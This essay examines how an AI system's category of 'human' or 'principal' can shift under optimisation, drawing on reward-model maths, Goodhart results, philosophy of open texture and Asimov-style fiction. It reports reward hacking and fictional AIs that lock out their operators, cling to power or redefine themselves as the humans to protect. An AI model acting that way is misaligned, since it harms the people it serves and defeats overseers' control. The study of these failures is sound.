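# How an AI system's idea of who is human, or who is its principal, can shift under optimisation

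## What a principal is, and how a category can shift under optimisation

A household robot ordered never to injure a human must be able to tell humans from everything else, and an office assistant that follows its user's requests must be able to tell the user from other people whose words reach it. Designers rarely define these categories in full. A system usually learns them in training, from examples and scores, and what it treats as human, or as its user, can differ from what its designers had in mind. The difference may do no harm for a long time, then matter a great deal once the system searches hard for ways to score well.

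The pattern is older than computers. In *Vitae philosophorum*, a collection of philosophers' lives (trans. R. D. Hicks, 1925), Diogenes Laertius writes that Plato won applause for defining man as a featherless, two-footed animal. Diogenes of Sinope plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture-room and announced that it was Plato's man. The definition then gained an extra clause, "having broad nails". World History Encyclopedia's *The Life of Diogenes of Sinope in Diogenes Laertius* describes the nails as "broad, flat" and attributes the addition to Plato himself. It also dates Diogenes Laertius to the third century CE, more than five hundred years after Plato, so the story may well be an invention.

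Whether or not the story is true, it gets the order of events right. The definition worked on everything an Athenian was likely to meet, since birds had feathers and no other familiar animal walked on two legs. Diogenes then looked at what the definition left out and deliberately made a counterexample. The repair excluded that counterexample but very little else. A chimpanzee taught to walk upright would still count as human, because it has two feet, no feathers and broad nails.

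*Conceptual Engineering*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, treats this exchange of definition and counterexample as a way of doing philosophy that runs from the Socratic dialogues into the twentieth century. Philosophers revise their definition after each counterexample, which makes sense only if there is a list of necessary and sufficient conditions to find. The post argues that concepts have no such list and, if that is right, the revisions could continue indefinitely.

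### The terms

A principal is a person or body whose instructions or interests an AI system should act on, such as the company that developed it, the business that deploys it or the user who types a request.

A category boundary separates what a system treats as a member of a category from what it does not. The boundary may be stated in an explicit rule, as Plato's was, or exist only in the system's behaviour. A neural network that brakes a car for pedestrians contains no sentence defining a pedestrian, but it brakes for some shapes and not others. People also mostly sort things without a rule. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) describes experiments in the 1970s by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who concluded that many categories form around a best example and that membership depends on similarity to it.

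The intended category is the set of things the designers meant. Plato's intended category was humankind, but his boundary enclosed every featherless biped, so it also included the plucked fowl.

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, such as a user's rating in place of the user's actual benefit. Optimisation pressure is how hard training or search pushes towards a high score on that stand-in. Under weak pressure, a system chooses among ordinary options, where the proxy and the real aim mostly agree, but stronger pressure brings in stranger options, where they may not. Goodhart's law is the name for the general tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises the measure.

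### Humans and principals

An AI system's principals are those it obeys or serves, while the category "human" determines whom it protects. The two categories only partly overlap, since a company can be a principal and most people are not principals of any given system.

A system can therefore be wrong about who is human or who its principal is without being wrong about both. A care robot might correctly identify humans and never harm them, but treat anyone who walks in, including a burglar, as a principal whose orders it should follow. Another robot might obey its owner faithfully but fail to count people in wheelchairs as people when it plans a path through a crowd.

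Being human depends, at least mostly, on what something is, while being a principal depends on a person's relation to the AI system. A woman who resigns from her firm can stop being a principal of its assistant, even though her face, voice and writing style haven't changed. Recognising her therefore doesn't establish whether the assistant should still follow her instructions.

### Reinforcement learning and reward models

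In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each action or after a series of actions. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters to make highly rewarded actions more likely, but the reward includes no explanation of why an action scored well.

In a video game the reward can come straight from the scoreboard. No scoreboard exists for a helpful answer to a question, so developers of language models often build one. They show people pairs of answers and record which of the two each person prefers. They then fit a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

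1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developers can then run reinforcement learning on the language model with the reward model in place of the people, and score millions of answers that no person will ever read.

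Developers can turn the optimisation pressure up or down. They commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model strays too far from its earlier behaviour, and a smaller penalty means more pressure. Search applies similar pressure without further training. The system generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, and picking the best of ten thousand applies much more pressure than picking the best of two.

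This arrangement matters for both categories. The reward model's boundaries come from the comparisons people happened to make, but it will also score answers quite unlike any of those. It predicts the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, who may be paid raters rather than the users who will later rely on the system. An answer's score depends on the user's judgement only so far as the raters shared it.

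### Knowing a category and acting on it

Diogenes knew that the fowl was not a man, but he applied the definition anyway. An AI system can likewise combine accurate knowledge with a faulty boundary. A language model might correctly explain what a human being is when asked, while its choices follow some other category that training rewarded.

In *Magical Categories*, an essay criticising a proposal to have machines value smiling faces and other signs of happiness, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes detecting that images differ from sorting them into the groups a particular person wants, two tasks that are easy to confuse. A trivial program can detect that the pixels in a photograph of a camouflaged tank differ from those in a photograph of an empty forest. But no extra pixel tells the program which group a new photograph belongs in, because an image is a positive example only relative to somebody's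 concept.

Greater intelligence helps a system describe the world and may help it work out what its designers meant, but it does not by itself make the system act on that meaning. For the same reason, how a system describes humans when asked is weak evidence of how it will treat them. An evaluator has to look at the system's choices, preferably in cases where acting on the correct description would conflict with the rewarded behaviour.

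### Open texture

Even if designers could copy their own concept of a human directly into a machine, that concept would be incomplete. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in his 1945 paper "Verifiability" that most empirical concepts have "open texture". One of his cases, quoted by Zeifert, is a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall, about the width of a spread hand. Past use of the word "man" doesn't settle whether it applies to this being, because speakers have never needed to decide.

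In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object a for which neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P holds of a.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. A word like "tall" is vague because people use it loosely, and a stipulation can fix that; Shapiro and Roberts suggest counting a man as tall from 1.835 metres. A stipulation can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance which new cases will raise doubts. Gold seemed to be precisely defined by its spectral lines, but Waismann asked what we would say of a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and gave off a new kind of radiation. Ogleznev (2022) points out in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* that Waismann's claim doesn't cover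 mathematical concepts such as "natural number", which an inductive definition fixes completely.

In an example that Shapiro and Roberts take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, people who used the word "mother" could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum, the woman who carried the foetus and the woman who reared the baby were normally the same person. Technology made it possible for them to be different women, and the existing meaning of the word did not settle which of them was the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts note that open texture often comes to light when a presupposition behind the normal use of a word fails. Optimisation is good at producing such failures. If a score depends on one of several features that normally occur together, a search for high scores will favour things that have that feature, whether or not they have the others.

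A community of speakers can decide the new cases, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A machine that meets a new case first has no such decision to follow. An ordinary trained classifier will still return a score for the man one span tall, unless its designers have given it some way to abstain, and the system will act on that score although nobody decided what it should be.

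Shapiro and Roberts argue that classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and botanists group them with oranges, and neither group is mistaken. This is their answer to the objection that "human" names a biological kind, so science will settle the strange cases however we use the word. Many philosophers do exempt natural kinds from open texture, and gold is now defined by its atomic number. But an AI system needs the category "human" in order to know whom to protect, and a genetic test doesn't settle that question, because a dish of living human cells would pass it.

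Hanoch Ben-Yami, who traces Waismann's idea back to Wittgenstein, makes other criticisms. He says that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and that he seems to think only definitions draw boundaries. The second criticism is fair, since a network can learn boundaries from training without any definition. But the difficulty remains, because designers who never defined a category have not decided its unforeseen cases either.

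Ordinary cases can also be doubtful. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles and roller skates. Zeifert observes that Waismann began with a strange thing and asked what to call it, whereas Hart began with a rule and asked what it covers, and that quite small variations are enough to create doubt when one starts from a rule. An AI system following instructions also starts from a rule, such as "Do what the user asks", which becomes uncertain when a child borrows a parent's account.

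### Why examples do not settle the boundary

Adding labelled examples rules out some boundaries between "human" and "not human", but many can remain. There are 2^4, or 16, possible black-and-white images two pixels wide and two pixels high, and 2^16, or 65,536, ways of sorting them into the two categories. After someone has labelled ten of the images, 2^6, or 64, ways of sorting them still agree with every label. Yudkowsky does the same count for images 256 pixels on a side, which have 65,536 pixels. That gives 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible boundaries, far too many for any feasible number of labels to narrow down much.

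The learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others, selects one boundary from all those that fit. Existing methods generalise well to new photographs of familiar things, so the number of boundaries that fit is not alarming by itself. It does mean that this success depends on the bias as well as the data, and that success on familiar things does not guarantee success on unfamiliar ones.

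Sometimes no method could learn the answer from the data. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long public dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that divide people over her case did not affect how anyone labelled those pictures.

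### How a boundary can go wrong

A system's idea of who is human, or who is its principal, can come apart from the intended category by several routes:

- Search finds the errors of a fixed boundary. The classifier or reward model stays as it is, and a hunt for high scores turns up things inside the boundary that no designer would have put there.
- Training settles on the wrong cue. Yudkowsky retells a story, whose source he never managed to trace, about an army network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks and had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Researchers speak of goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.
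- A new model of the world replaces the one in which the category had its meaning. A system that once represented people as whole bodies might come to represent them as collections of cells, with no obvious place for the old category, a situation known as an ontological crisis.
- Altering the category or the people pays. A system that scores by the share of humans who are satisfied can raise its score by counting fewer of the dissatisfied as human, or by changing people until they are easier to satisfy.
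- Training moves whose approval the system works for. It may begin by serving its user and end by serving whoever, or whatever, assigns the score.

Only some of these are drift in the strict sense, in which the boundary itself moves over time. The boundary moves when a new world model displaces the old one, when a system changes who counts, and when training shifts whose approval it works for. It doesn't move in the other cases. Search against a fixed boundary finds things that already met the definition, as the plucked fowl met Plato's from the day he gave it. The network in the tank story had the wrong boundary when its training ended and kept it. A system that makes people easier to satisfy changes the people while the boundary stays the same. An engineer who compares a system's classifications this month with last month's, on the same test cases, has a fair chance of noticing a boundary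 that moves, but the comparison won't reveal one that was wrong all along.

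## Machines in fiction that redefine people or their masters

Fiction writers imagined machines with a strange idea of who is human, or who is in charge, decades before anyone could build a system that could make that mistake. Many of these plots draw on the work of Isaac Asimov, an American science-fiction writer whose robots follow the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one be harmed. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

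Asimov's laws make every human a principal of every robot, but they don't define a human. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as thought experiments about a design. He points out that a designer could describe human beings to a robot by skin colour, height or accent, and so manipulate its behaviour without changing the laws. He examined the laws partly because he thought roboticists and software developers knew them well enough to be influenced by them in their work.

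The machines in these stories go wrong for four main reasons. Their makers chose a bad definition, the machines learned from one bad sample, an accident damaged them, or they reasoned from their orders to a new idea of who counts as human or as their master.

### Definitions chosen by the makers

In Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria tell their robots that only those who speak with a Solarian accent are human. Overseer robots apply the test, and simpler robots accept an overseer's word on whether a creature is human. The First Law is still in force, but it doesn't protect visitors from other worlds, so the robots attack them without any internal conflict.

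An accent is a poor test of humanity, since it would accept a recording of a Solarian and reject a Solarian who was mute. But the Solarians wanted machines that would harm outsiders, so the robots' category of human is much the same as the one their makers intended, and the robots are dangerous to everyone the makers left out. The robots had this definition from the start, so it didn't drift.

An owner can also exploit a narrow definition of "human". In Asimov's *Lucky Starr and the Rings of Saturn* (1958), the people of Sirius have bred themselves to be tall and alike. One of them convinces his robot that Bigman Jones, a much shorter man, isn't human, and the robot almost kills Jones on its owner's orders.

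Someone who controls what a robot knows can make it harm people without changing its definition of a human. The detective in *The Naked Sun* (1957) imagines a warship run by a robotic brain, with no people aboard. The brain might assume that every other ship was also empty and destroy them all, even though its definition of a human was correct. Clarke quotes the detective's complaint that roboticists had left words out of the First Law, which forbids a robot only from doing what it knows will injure a human.

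In *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), a story by a writer who uses the name Iceman, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its *My Little Pony* cartoon, according to the fiction wiki TV Tropes. Hanna, an AI expert who heads the game studio, builds an AI version of the cartoon's Princess Celestia and gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI needs people's consent to upload them, which means they give up their bodies to live as software inside the game. According to TV Tropes, it comes to understand human psychology so well, and to have so much influence over the world, that it could arrange events until almost anyone would agree. Some readers took the story for wish-fulfilment and had to be told that it was horror.

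A machine built to satisfy everybody needs a rule for who counts as "everybody". If the programmers fix that rule in code, any mind outside it, such as an alien's, is only material for the machine to use. The machine would also have no reason to widen the rule, since that would divert resources from the people already included.

### One bad sample and one damaged probe

In the *Doctor Who* story "The Empty Child" (2005), set in London during the Blitz, an alien medical craft crashes and releases microscopic machines that repair injured bodies. The first human they find is a dead boy in a gas mask. They have no other example of a human, so they treat the mask and injuries as normal anatomy and revive him in that form. They then "repair" other people to match, giving them the same wounds and fusing gas masks to their faces.

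The machines have orders to heal, and they carry them out quickly and well on everyone they reach. Their error is an extreme case of learning from too few examples. They correct it when the boy's mother embraces him and her body gives them a second, better pattern for a human being, which they use to restore everyone.

In the *Star Trek* episode "The Changeling" (1967), a machine misidentifies its principal. The space probe Nomad, built by a scientist named Jackson Roykirk, left Earth to look for new life. It was damaged in a collision and then merged with an alien probe designed to sterilise soil samples. The combined machine now looks for anything imperfect, including living things, and sterilises it. When it meets Captain James Kirk, it matches his surname to the end of Roykirk's and takes him for its creator.

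Nomad mistakes Kirk for its creator, Roykirk, and this protects Kirk's crew. The probe has already killed billions of people elsewhere, and it holds back on the ship largely because Kirk tells it to. Kirk finally points out that he isn't Roykirk. Nomad has therefore made an error, which makes it imperfect, so its own mission requires its destruction. The damage changed both the probe's mission and whom it obeyed, but only the change of mission led to deaths.

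### Reasoning from the orders

Asimov's "Reason" (1941) also has a robot with the wrong master, although this one is undamaged. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, assemble the robot QT-1, or Cutie, to run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. They tell Cutie that humans built him and that people on Earth depend on the beam. He doesn't believe them and works out his own account, which is set out in Shmoop's *I, Robot "Reason" Summary*. He knows that he exists, because he thinks. He concludes that humans can't have built him, because robots are much better than humans, and that the energy converter must be the Master, because everyone on the station attends to it.

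Cutie's argument rests on the premise, identified by the study guide LitCharts, that no being can create another superior to itself. The premise is doubtful at best, since people build cranes stronger than themselves, but Cutie follows it consistently and evidence doesn't change his mind. When the engineers assemble another robot in front of him, he says they only put together parts the Master had made.

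Cutie shuts the engineers out of the control room. When an electron storm threatens to knock the beam off target and devastate part of Earth, he holds the beam steady. The engineers decide that his beliefs make no practical difference, since he reads the same dials to serve the Master that they had read to protect Earth.

They are right only as long as following the dials gives people everything they want. If Earth had asked the station to turn off the beam, nobody aboard could have made Cutie do it. He runs the station well because what he thinks his false master wants happens to be what his real masters want.

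The First Law doesn't quite explain Cutie's good behaviour. Clarke quotes an engineer's theory that Cutie knows he can keep the beam more stable than humans can, so the law obliges him to keep them away from the controls. But Cutie doesn't believe there are any people on Earth to protect. Asimov wrote the story before he had published the laws in full, and he added references to them later, which is probably why the explanation fits badly.

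In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines manage the world's economy and are bound by the First Law. They start to make small errors that harm people connected with a movement opposed to them. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have come to read "a human being" in the First Law as "humanity". Humanity would suffer if it lost them, so they do slight harm to a few opponents to stay in control. In a passage quoted by Clarke, a Machine still can't harm a person "more than minimally, and that only to save a greater number".

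The Machines' role makes the change almost unavoidable. A household robot can usually avoid hurting anyone, but every decision about a world economy leaves somebody worse off, so a law that forbade harming any individual would forbid every decision. The obvious solution is to consider the total harm across all people, but then the law no longer guarantees each person protection from harm.

It also leaves a great deal undecided. In a later Asimov story, collected in *The Complete Robot*, a character recalls that the Machines shut themselves down because they reasoned that humanity would come to depend on them, and that this too was harm. The same law and the same concern for humanity had earlier led them to hold on to power.

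In *Robots and Empire*, the robots Daneel and Giskard learn that the Solarians have changed their robots' definition of a human being. They realise that the laws depend on the definitions designers supply, and decide for themselves that all members of the species *Homo sapiens* are human. One robot starts to suggest that robots might also be able to modify the laws, but, as Clarke recounts, the thought disturbs him so much that he can't finish the sentence. Daneel later states a "Zeroth Law" that ranks above the First and forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm.

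A human roboticist objects that humanity is an abstraction, because one can point to an injured person but not to injured humanity. The reply is that a robot able to sense minds can detect the hum of mental activity from Earth's whole population, and might imagine a similar hum from the galaxy, so it can point to humanity. This replaces the abstraction with a proxy, the hum. A louder hum could come from more people or from more frightened ones, and it does not obviously show how well they are living. Giskard acts on the Zeroth Law at the end of the novel, and his uncertainty about whether he has helped humanity destroys his brain.

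### "That Thou Art Mindful of Him"

In this 1974 story, the manufacturer U.S. Robots instructs its machines to judge whose orders to obey. It has leased robots mainly for work in space, where experts gave the orders. On Earth, a robot would also hear orders from children, criminals and well-meaning fools. Keith Harriman, the director of research, therefore develops the JG series, which assesses traits such as a person's age, social and professional position, intelligence, maturity and social responsibility before deciding whether to obey.

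Older robots made no such assessments. In Asimov's "Feminine Intuition", from the same collection, Susan Calvin explains that a robot treats all people as equal because the First Law protects any human being. When every action would hurt someone, the designers had robots protect the larger number of people. Harriman gives the example of a choice between a talented young artist and five elderly people "of no particular worth", and the robot George Ten answers that it should let the artist come to harm.

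Opponents of robots object that a machine has no right to rank people. Harriman can't answer them, so he asks George Ten to find a solution from a non-human standpoint and forbids him to mention the project to anyone else. George Ten also turns down Harriman's help, because a human's remarks might have the partial force of an order and inhibit his thinking. He asks for another robot, George Nine, explaining that he finds it hard to abandon his own ideas and that a second mind might see the gaps.

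George Nine is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it is an earlier model from the same series, with a simpler version of the same kind of brain, and is likely to miss whatever George Ten misses. Their conversations tend to end with one telling the other that they agree.

The two robots first solve the company's commercial problem. They propose small robotic birds, bees and worms that do one harmless job each and so don't need the Three Laws, and U.S. Robots wins the government over with a bird that eats only fruit flies. Harriman keeps the Georges in storage, where they whisper to each other at long intervals and return to the question of whom to obey. Their argument runs as follows:

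1. To apply the Second Law, a robot must decide which human beings to obey, so it needs a definition of "human being".
2. Outward appearance can't supply the definition, because two people who look alike may differ in intelligence, education, maturity and responsibility.
3. In the Second Law, "a human being" must therefore mean one who is fit by mind, character and knowledge to give the order, and if several people are involved, the fittest of them.
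4. The First Law still protects all human beings, but if somebody has to be harmed, the fittest should be harmed least.
5. Shape and form are irrelevant to fitness. George Nine judges George Ten to be the fittest individual he has met, and so a human being.

The argument goes wrong in the third step, where the Georges turn the test for which humans to obey into a test for who is human. Harriman's question about whom a robot should obey assumed that everyone under consideration was already human. A soldier who obeys his sergeant and ignores a passer-by doesn't conclude that the passer-by isn't a person. But Asimov's laws use "human being" both for those a robot obeys and for those it protects, so a change meant to affect only whom robots obey also changes whom they protect. The fourth step then gives the robots themselves first claim to protection.

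Clarke sees in this ending and the later novels a general tendency for robots to extend "human" to themselves and finally to apply it to nobody else, but the stories don't fit together. Daneel and Giskard consider the question directly and choose *Homo sapiens*, while the Georges reach their conclusion in a future that Asimov's other robot stories leave out.

### Optimisation in the plots

Rewards in training don't cause any of these machines to change its idea of who is human or who its master is. The Solarians' robots and the medical machines already have a faulty definition before they act on it, and the collision would have altered Nomad's orders even if no one had ever scored its performance. Cutie, the Machines and the Georges do change their definitions, but through argument.

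*Friendship is Optimal* comes closest to showing such a shift, since its AI pursues a single objective with enormous skill. Even there, optimisation mainly weakens the requirement of consent, and the AI changes people without changing its idea of who is human. The rule that people must agree to be uploaded protects them while the AI can only make them an offer, but much less once it can arrange their lives so that they will say yes.

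"The Evitable Conflict" involves a similar pressure, because a Machine trying to do the best for everyone keeps finding one person in the way. Asimov doesn't say the Machines adopted the new reading because it let them reach better results, though a reader could easily suppose so.

Stories in which training causes the shift are probably scarce because training is hard to convey in dialogue. A robot can explain an argument to another character in a page, and the reader can look for the mistake. Training makes a very large number of small adjustments, none of which comes with a reason, so a character would have little to say about them.

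### What fiction can show

A story can refute the claim that a rule is safe in all circumstances with a single counterexample, as Diogenes refuted Plato's definition of man with a plucked fowl. For the Three Laws, Asimov needed only one consistent way of obeying them that ended badly. The robots don't have to be malicious or stupid, and the reader can check each step without knowing anything about their imaginary positronic brains. Clarke tries to write down all the extra laws that are implicit in the stories. His list grows long and legalistic, and he infers that any realistic set of rules would lose the simplicity that made the original three attractive.

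The stories are no evidence of how often such failures would happen, because their writers chose plots in which something goes wrong. Asimov admitted, in a remark that Clarke quotes, that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to provide the conflicts he needed for new stories.

Asimov places "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" beside "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which a robot gradually replaces its parts with organic ones and wins recognition as a man by accepting death. A robot comes to count as human in both stories, but he calls the first a story of robot as menace and the second a story of robot as pathos. Asimov chose this difference and could have written either story the other way round.

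Fiction also gives robots abilities that engineers would have to build. Murphy and Woods (2009) note in *Beyond Asimov* that most of Asimov's stories assume "functional morality", the ability to make moral decisions. They also stress that no technology can ensure timely and correct action in every situation. A real robot may fail to detect a person at all, whereas Asimov's robots tend to recognise people at once and then reason badly about what they owe them.

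Writers can also put plot ahead of plausibility. The LessWrong post *the real fanfic is the friends we made along the way* describes how early readers of one story about an AI objected to the AI's goal. They thought the AI could not have acquired the goal by accident, and saw no reason for anyone to have given it one. The story's author wanted above all to entertain and move readers, and accepted that the story would teach less as a result.

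*Friendship is Optimal* has had a similar reassessment. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the fan-fiction site FIMFiction, marked the story's eleventh anniversary by calling it a product of its time that "did not predict how things have turned out". According to the post, people a decade earlier expected an AI to think in symbols and maximise a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. They expected somebody to write a "seed AI" that would repeatedly improve its own source code. Because human values are complex and fragile, the programmers would probably get the formula wrong, and the AI's goals would conflict with what people wanted.

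The criticism matters most for definitions written into code, since language models learn the category "human" from examples. The medical machines in "The Empty Child" resemble language models more than Hanna's AI does, although they learned from only one boy. But the post is about a forecast, and it can be right about that without weakening the story's point about consent. That point would apply to any system that is persuasive enough and benefits when people agree, however it acquired its goals.

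## Searching for whatever a classifier scores as most human

A classifier with a fixed boundary can still fail once a system searches for inputs that it scores as human. Its rare mistakes do little harm while its inputs are only what a camera happens to record, but a search for the highest-scoring input, or for the easiest one to produce that still passes, may return mostly mistakes.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

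In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give intelligent machines an unconditional love of people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines, with human happiness as the reward and unhappiness as the punishment. Yudkowsky wrote in a book chapter that an AI built this way would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

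Hibbard (2006) answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He added that he had moved beyond hard-wired recognition and that critics should address his newer ideas. In *Reply to AIRisk* he argued that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones. He accused Yudkowsky of "obvious contradictory assumptions" for imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

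Yudkowsky answers that the AI could clearly distinguish molecular smiley faces from human smiles and still count both as smiles. He imagines a training set in which three smiles are labelled "yes", while frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labelled "no". The mature AI then encounters a fourth smile, some galaxies and some molecular smiley faces. The training labels fit both a rule that groups the molecular faces with the smiles and a rule that groups them with the galaxies. Which rule is right depends on the designers' purpose. Somebody sorting artworks, for example, might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

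Yudkowsky also supposes that Hibbard succeeds in making the AI's idea of a smile match his own in every case. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the design seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire a face into a permanent smile and manufacture copies. Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that human expressions of agreement would help to define happiness. Yudkowsky thinks the result would be the same, with the AI mass-producing things that its own concept classifies as programmers saying yes.

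Hibbard was right that a network can learn this particular distinction, provided somebody thinks of tiny smiley faces and labels them "no". Like adding broad nails to Plato's definition of man, this fixes only a counterexample that somebody has already thought of. His charge of contradiction is weaker, because an AI can notice a difference without having a reason to act on it. If it is rewarded for everything its classifier calls a smile, it gains nothing by leaving out the smiles its designers would reject.

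Yudkowsky showed that the training labels don't rule out molecular smiley faces, but he didn't show that a real network would generalise that way. Neither man had a system on which to test it.

### A classifier with 99.9 per cent accuracy

In an invented example, a system must put a person in each of 500 rooms, and a classifier checks the rooms. The system can choose from 1,000,000 arrangements of a room's contents, of which 10,000 contain a person. The classifier accepts all 10,000. It also accepts 0.1 per cent of the other 990,000, or 990 arrangements that contain lookalikes such as mannequins and life-sized photographs.

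The classifier sorts 99.9 per cent of the million arrangements correctly. Of the 10,990 it accepts, 990 are false, or 9 per cent. Now suppose that every lookalike costs less than any real case, since a mannequin draws no wages. The share of false cases then depends on how the system chooses:

| What the system takes | False cases | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| 500 accepted arrangements at random | about 45 | 9% |
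| The cheapest 500 | 500 | 100% |
| The cheapest 2,000 | 990 | 49.5% |
| All 10,990 | 990 | 9% |

The system that takes the cheapest 500 puts a dummy in every room, even though the classifier's boundary and accuracy haven't changed.

A better classifier helps, but a wider search can cancel the gain. If the classifier made a tenth as many false acceptances, only 99 lookalikes would pass, and the cheapest 500 choices would include 401 real people. But if the system could also search ten times as many arrangements of the same kind, it would again find 990 lookalikes, and all 500 choices would be lookalikes.

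This result depends mostly on the assumption about cost. If cost were unrelated to whether an arrangement was real, the cheapest 500 would contain about 45 false cases, the same as a random draw. Search does the most damage when the system has some other reason to prefer the options that the classifier gets wrong. It often has such a reason to prefer imitations of people, because they need no food, pay or persuasion.

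Similar errors have occurred in robotics. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models that judge robots from images, cites work on a model called RoboReward, which wrongly passed robots that had carried out a task on the wrong object. In the study's own tests, a visual reward model's hidden errors were in the cases that optimisation amplifies.

### How much of a high score is error

Many systems use a numerical score in place of a yes-or-no test. Let V be an option's true value, E the error in measuring it, and U = V + E the proxy score that the system sees. Suppose that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. Among options that score u, the average true value is

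E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where E[...] means an average and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The formula follows from a property of normal variables, that the best prediction of V from U is a straight line with slope Cov(V, U)/Var(U). The error is independent of V, so the covariance on top is just Var(V), and the variance underneath is the sum of the two variances.

If the value and the error have equal variance, the slope is one half, and an option that scores 4 has an average true value of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the value, that average is 1. A positive score is higher than the average true value of the options that get it, but options with higher scores are still better on average, so searching harder keeps helping. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when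 the error is normal.

The result changes when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Human heights are light-tailed, so two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both tall. Fortunes are heavy-tailed, and if two strangers have ten billion dollars between them, one is probably a billionaire and the other probably has an ordinary bank balance. Similarly, when a score is the sum of light-tailed value and heavy-tailed error, a very high score comes almost entirely from the error, and the value is unremarkable.

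Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error in a score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of options scoring above a threshold t falls back to the average of all options as t grows, so extreme selection ends up no better than picking at random. In a compatible result, *On Goodhart's law* finds that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top scores goes with a lower true value.

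The usual penalty for straying from earlier behaviour might limit this damage. Developers measure the distance as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the old model's probability of producing output x and P(x) is the new one's. An output that the old model produced 2 per cent of the time costs log(1/0.02), or about 3.9 units, if the new model produces nothing else. With a heavy-tailed error, as Kwa and colleagues prove, this penalty can fail completely. A model can behave almost exactly as before and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous false score. Its average reward then rises as high as one likes while its distance from the old model shrinks towards zero.

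They then looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and one also scored 16,000 replies from a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although one set was ambiguous. A search found some high-scoring sequences, but the chat model was very unlikely to write them, so using the highest-scoring one just 1 per cent of the time would have added over 13 units of divergence and raised the score by only a few hundredths of a point. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones.

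Light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of the value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. In their counterexample, a measure is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones, with normally distributed errors that average zero. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling options with large positive errors, because these are more common than options good enough to earn such scores.

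### Regressional and extremal effects

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects, two of which matter most here. A regressional effect occurs because the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly. The normal formula above describes this effect, and a coach who knows it can correct for the error by expecting less of the tallest recruits than their height suggests.

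An extremal effect occurs when optimisation goes outside the range in which the correlation held. For example, if longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, the model learns to score longer answers higher, and a system trained against it keeps adding words after they stop helping. *Embedded Agency* describes this effect as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the system is scaled up.

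*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a worked example in which a model gives one of three answers. The reward is 0.6 times the answer's true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
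| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In the model's ordinary output, the reward correlates strongly with acceptability, at about 0.88. But the third answer has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. Training that only maximised the reward would make the model give that answer every time, and average acceptability would fall from 0.74 to 0.4.

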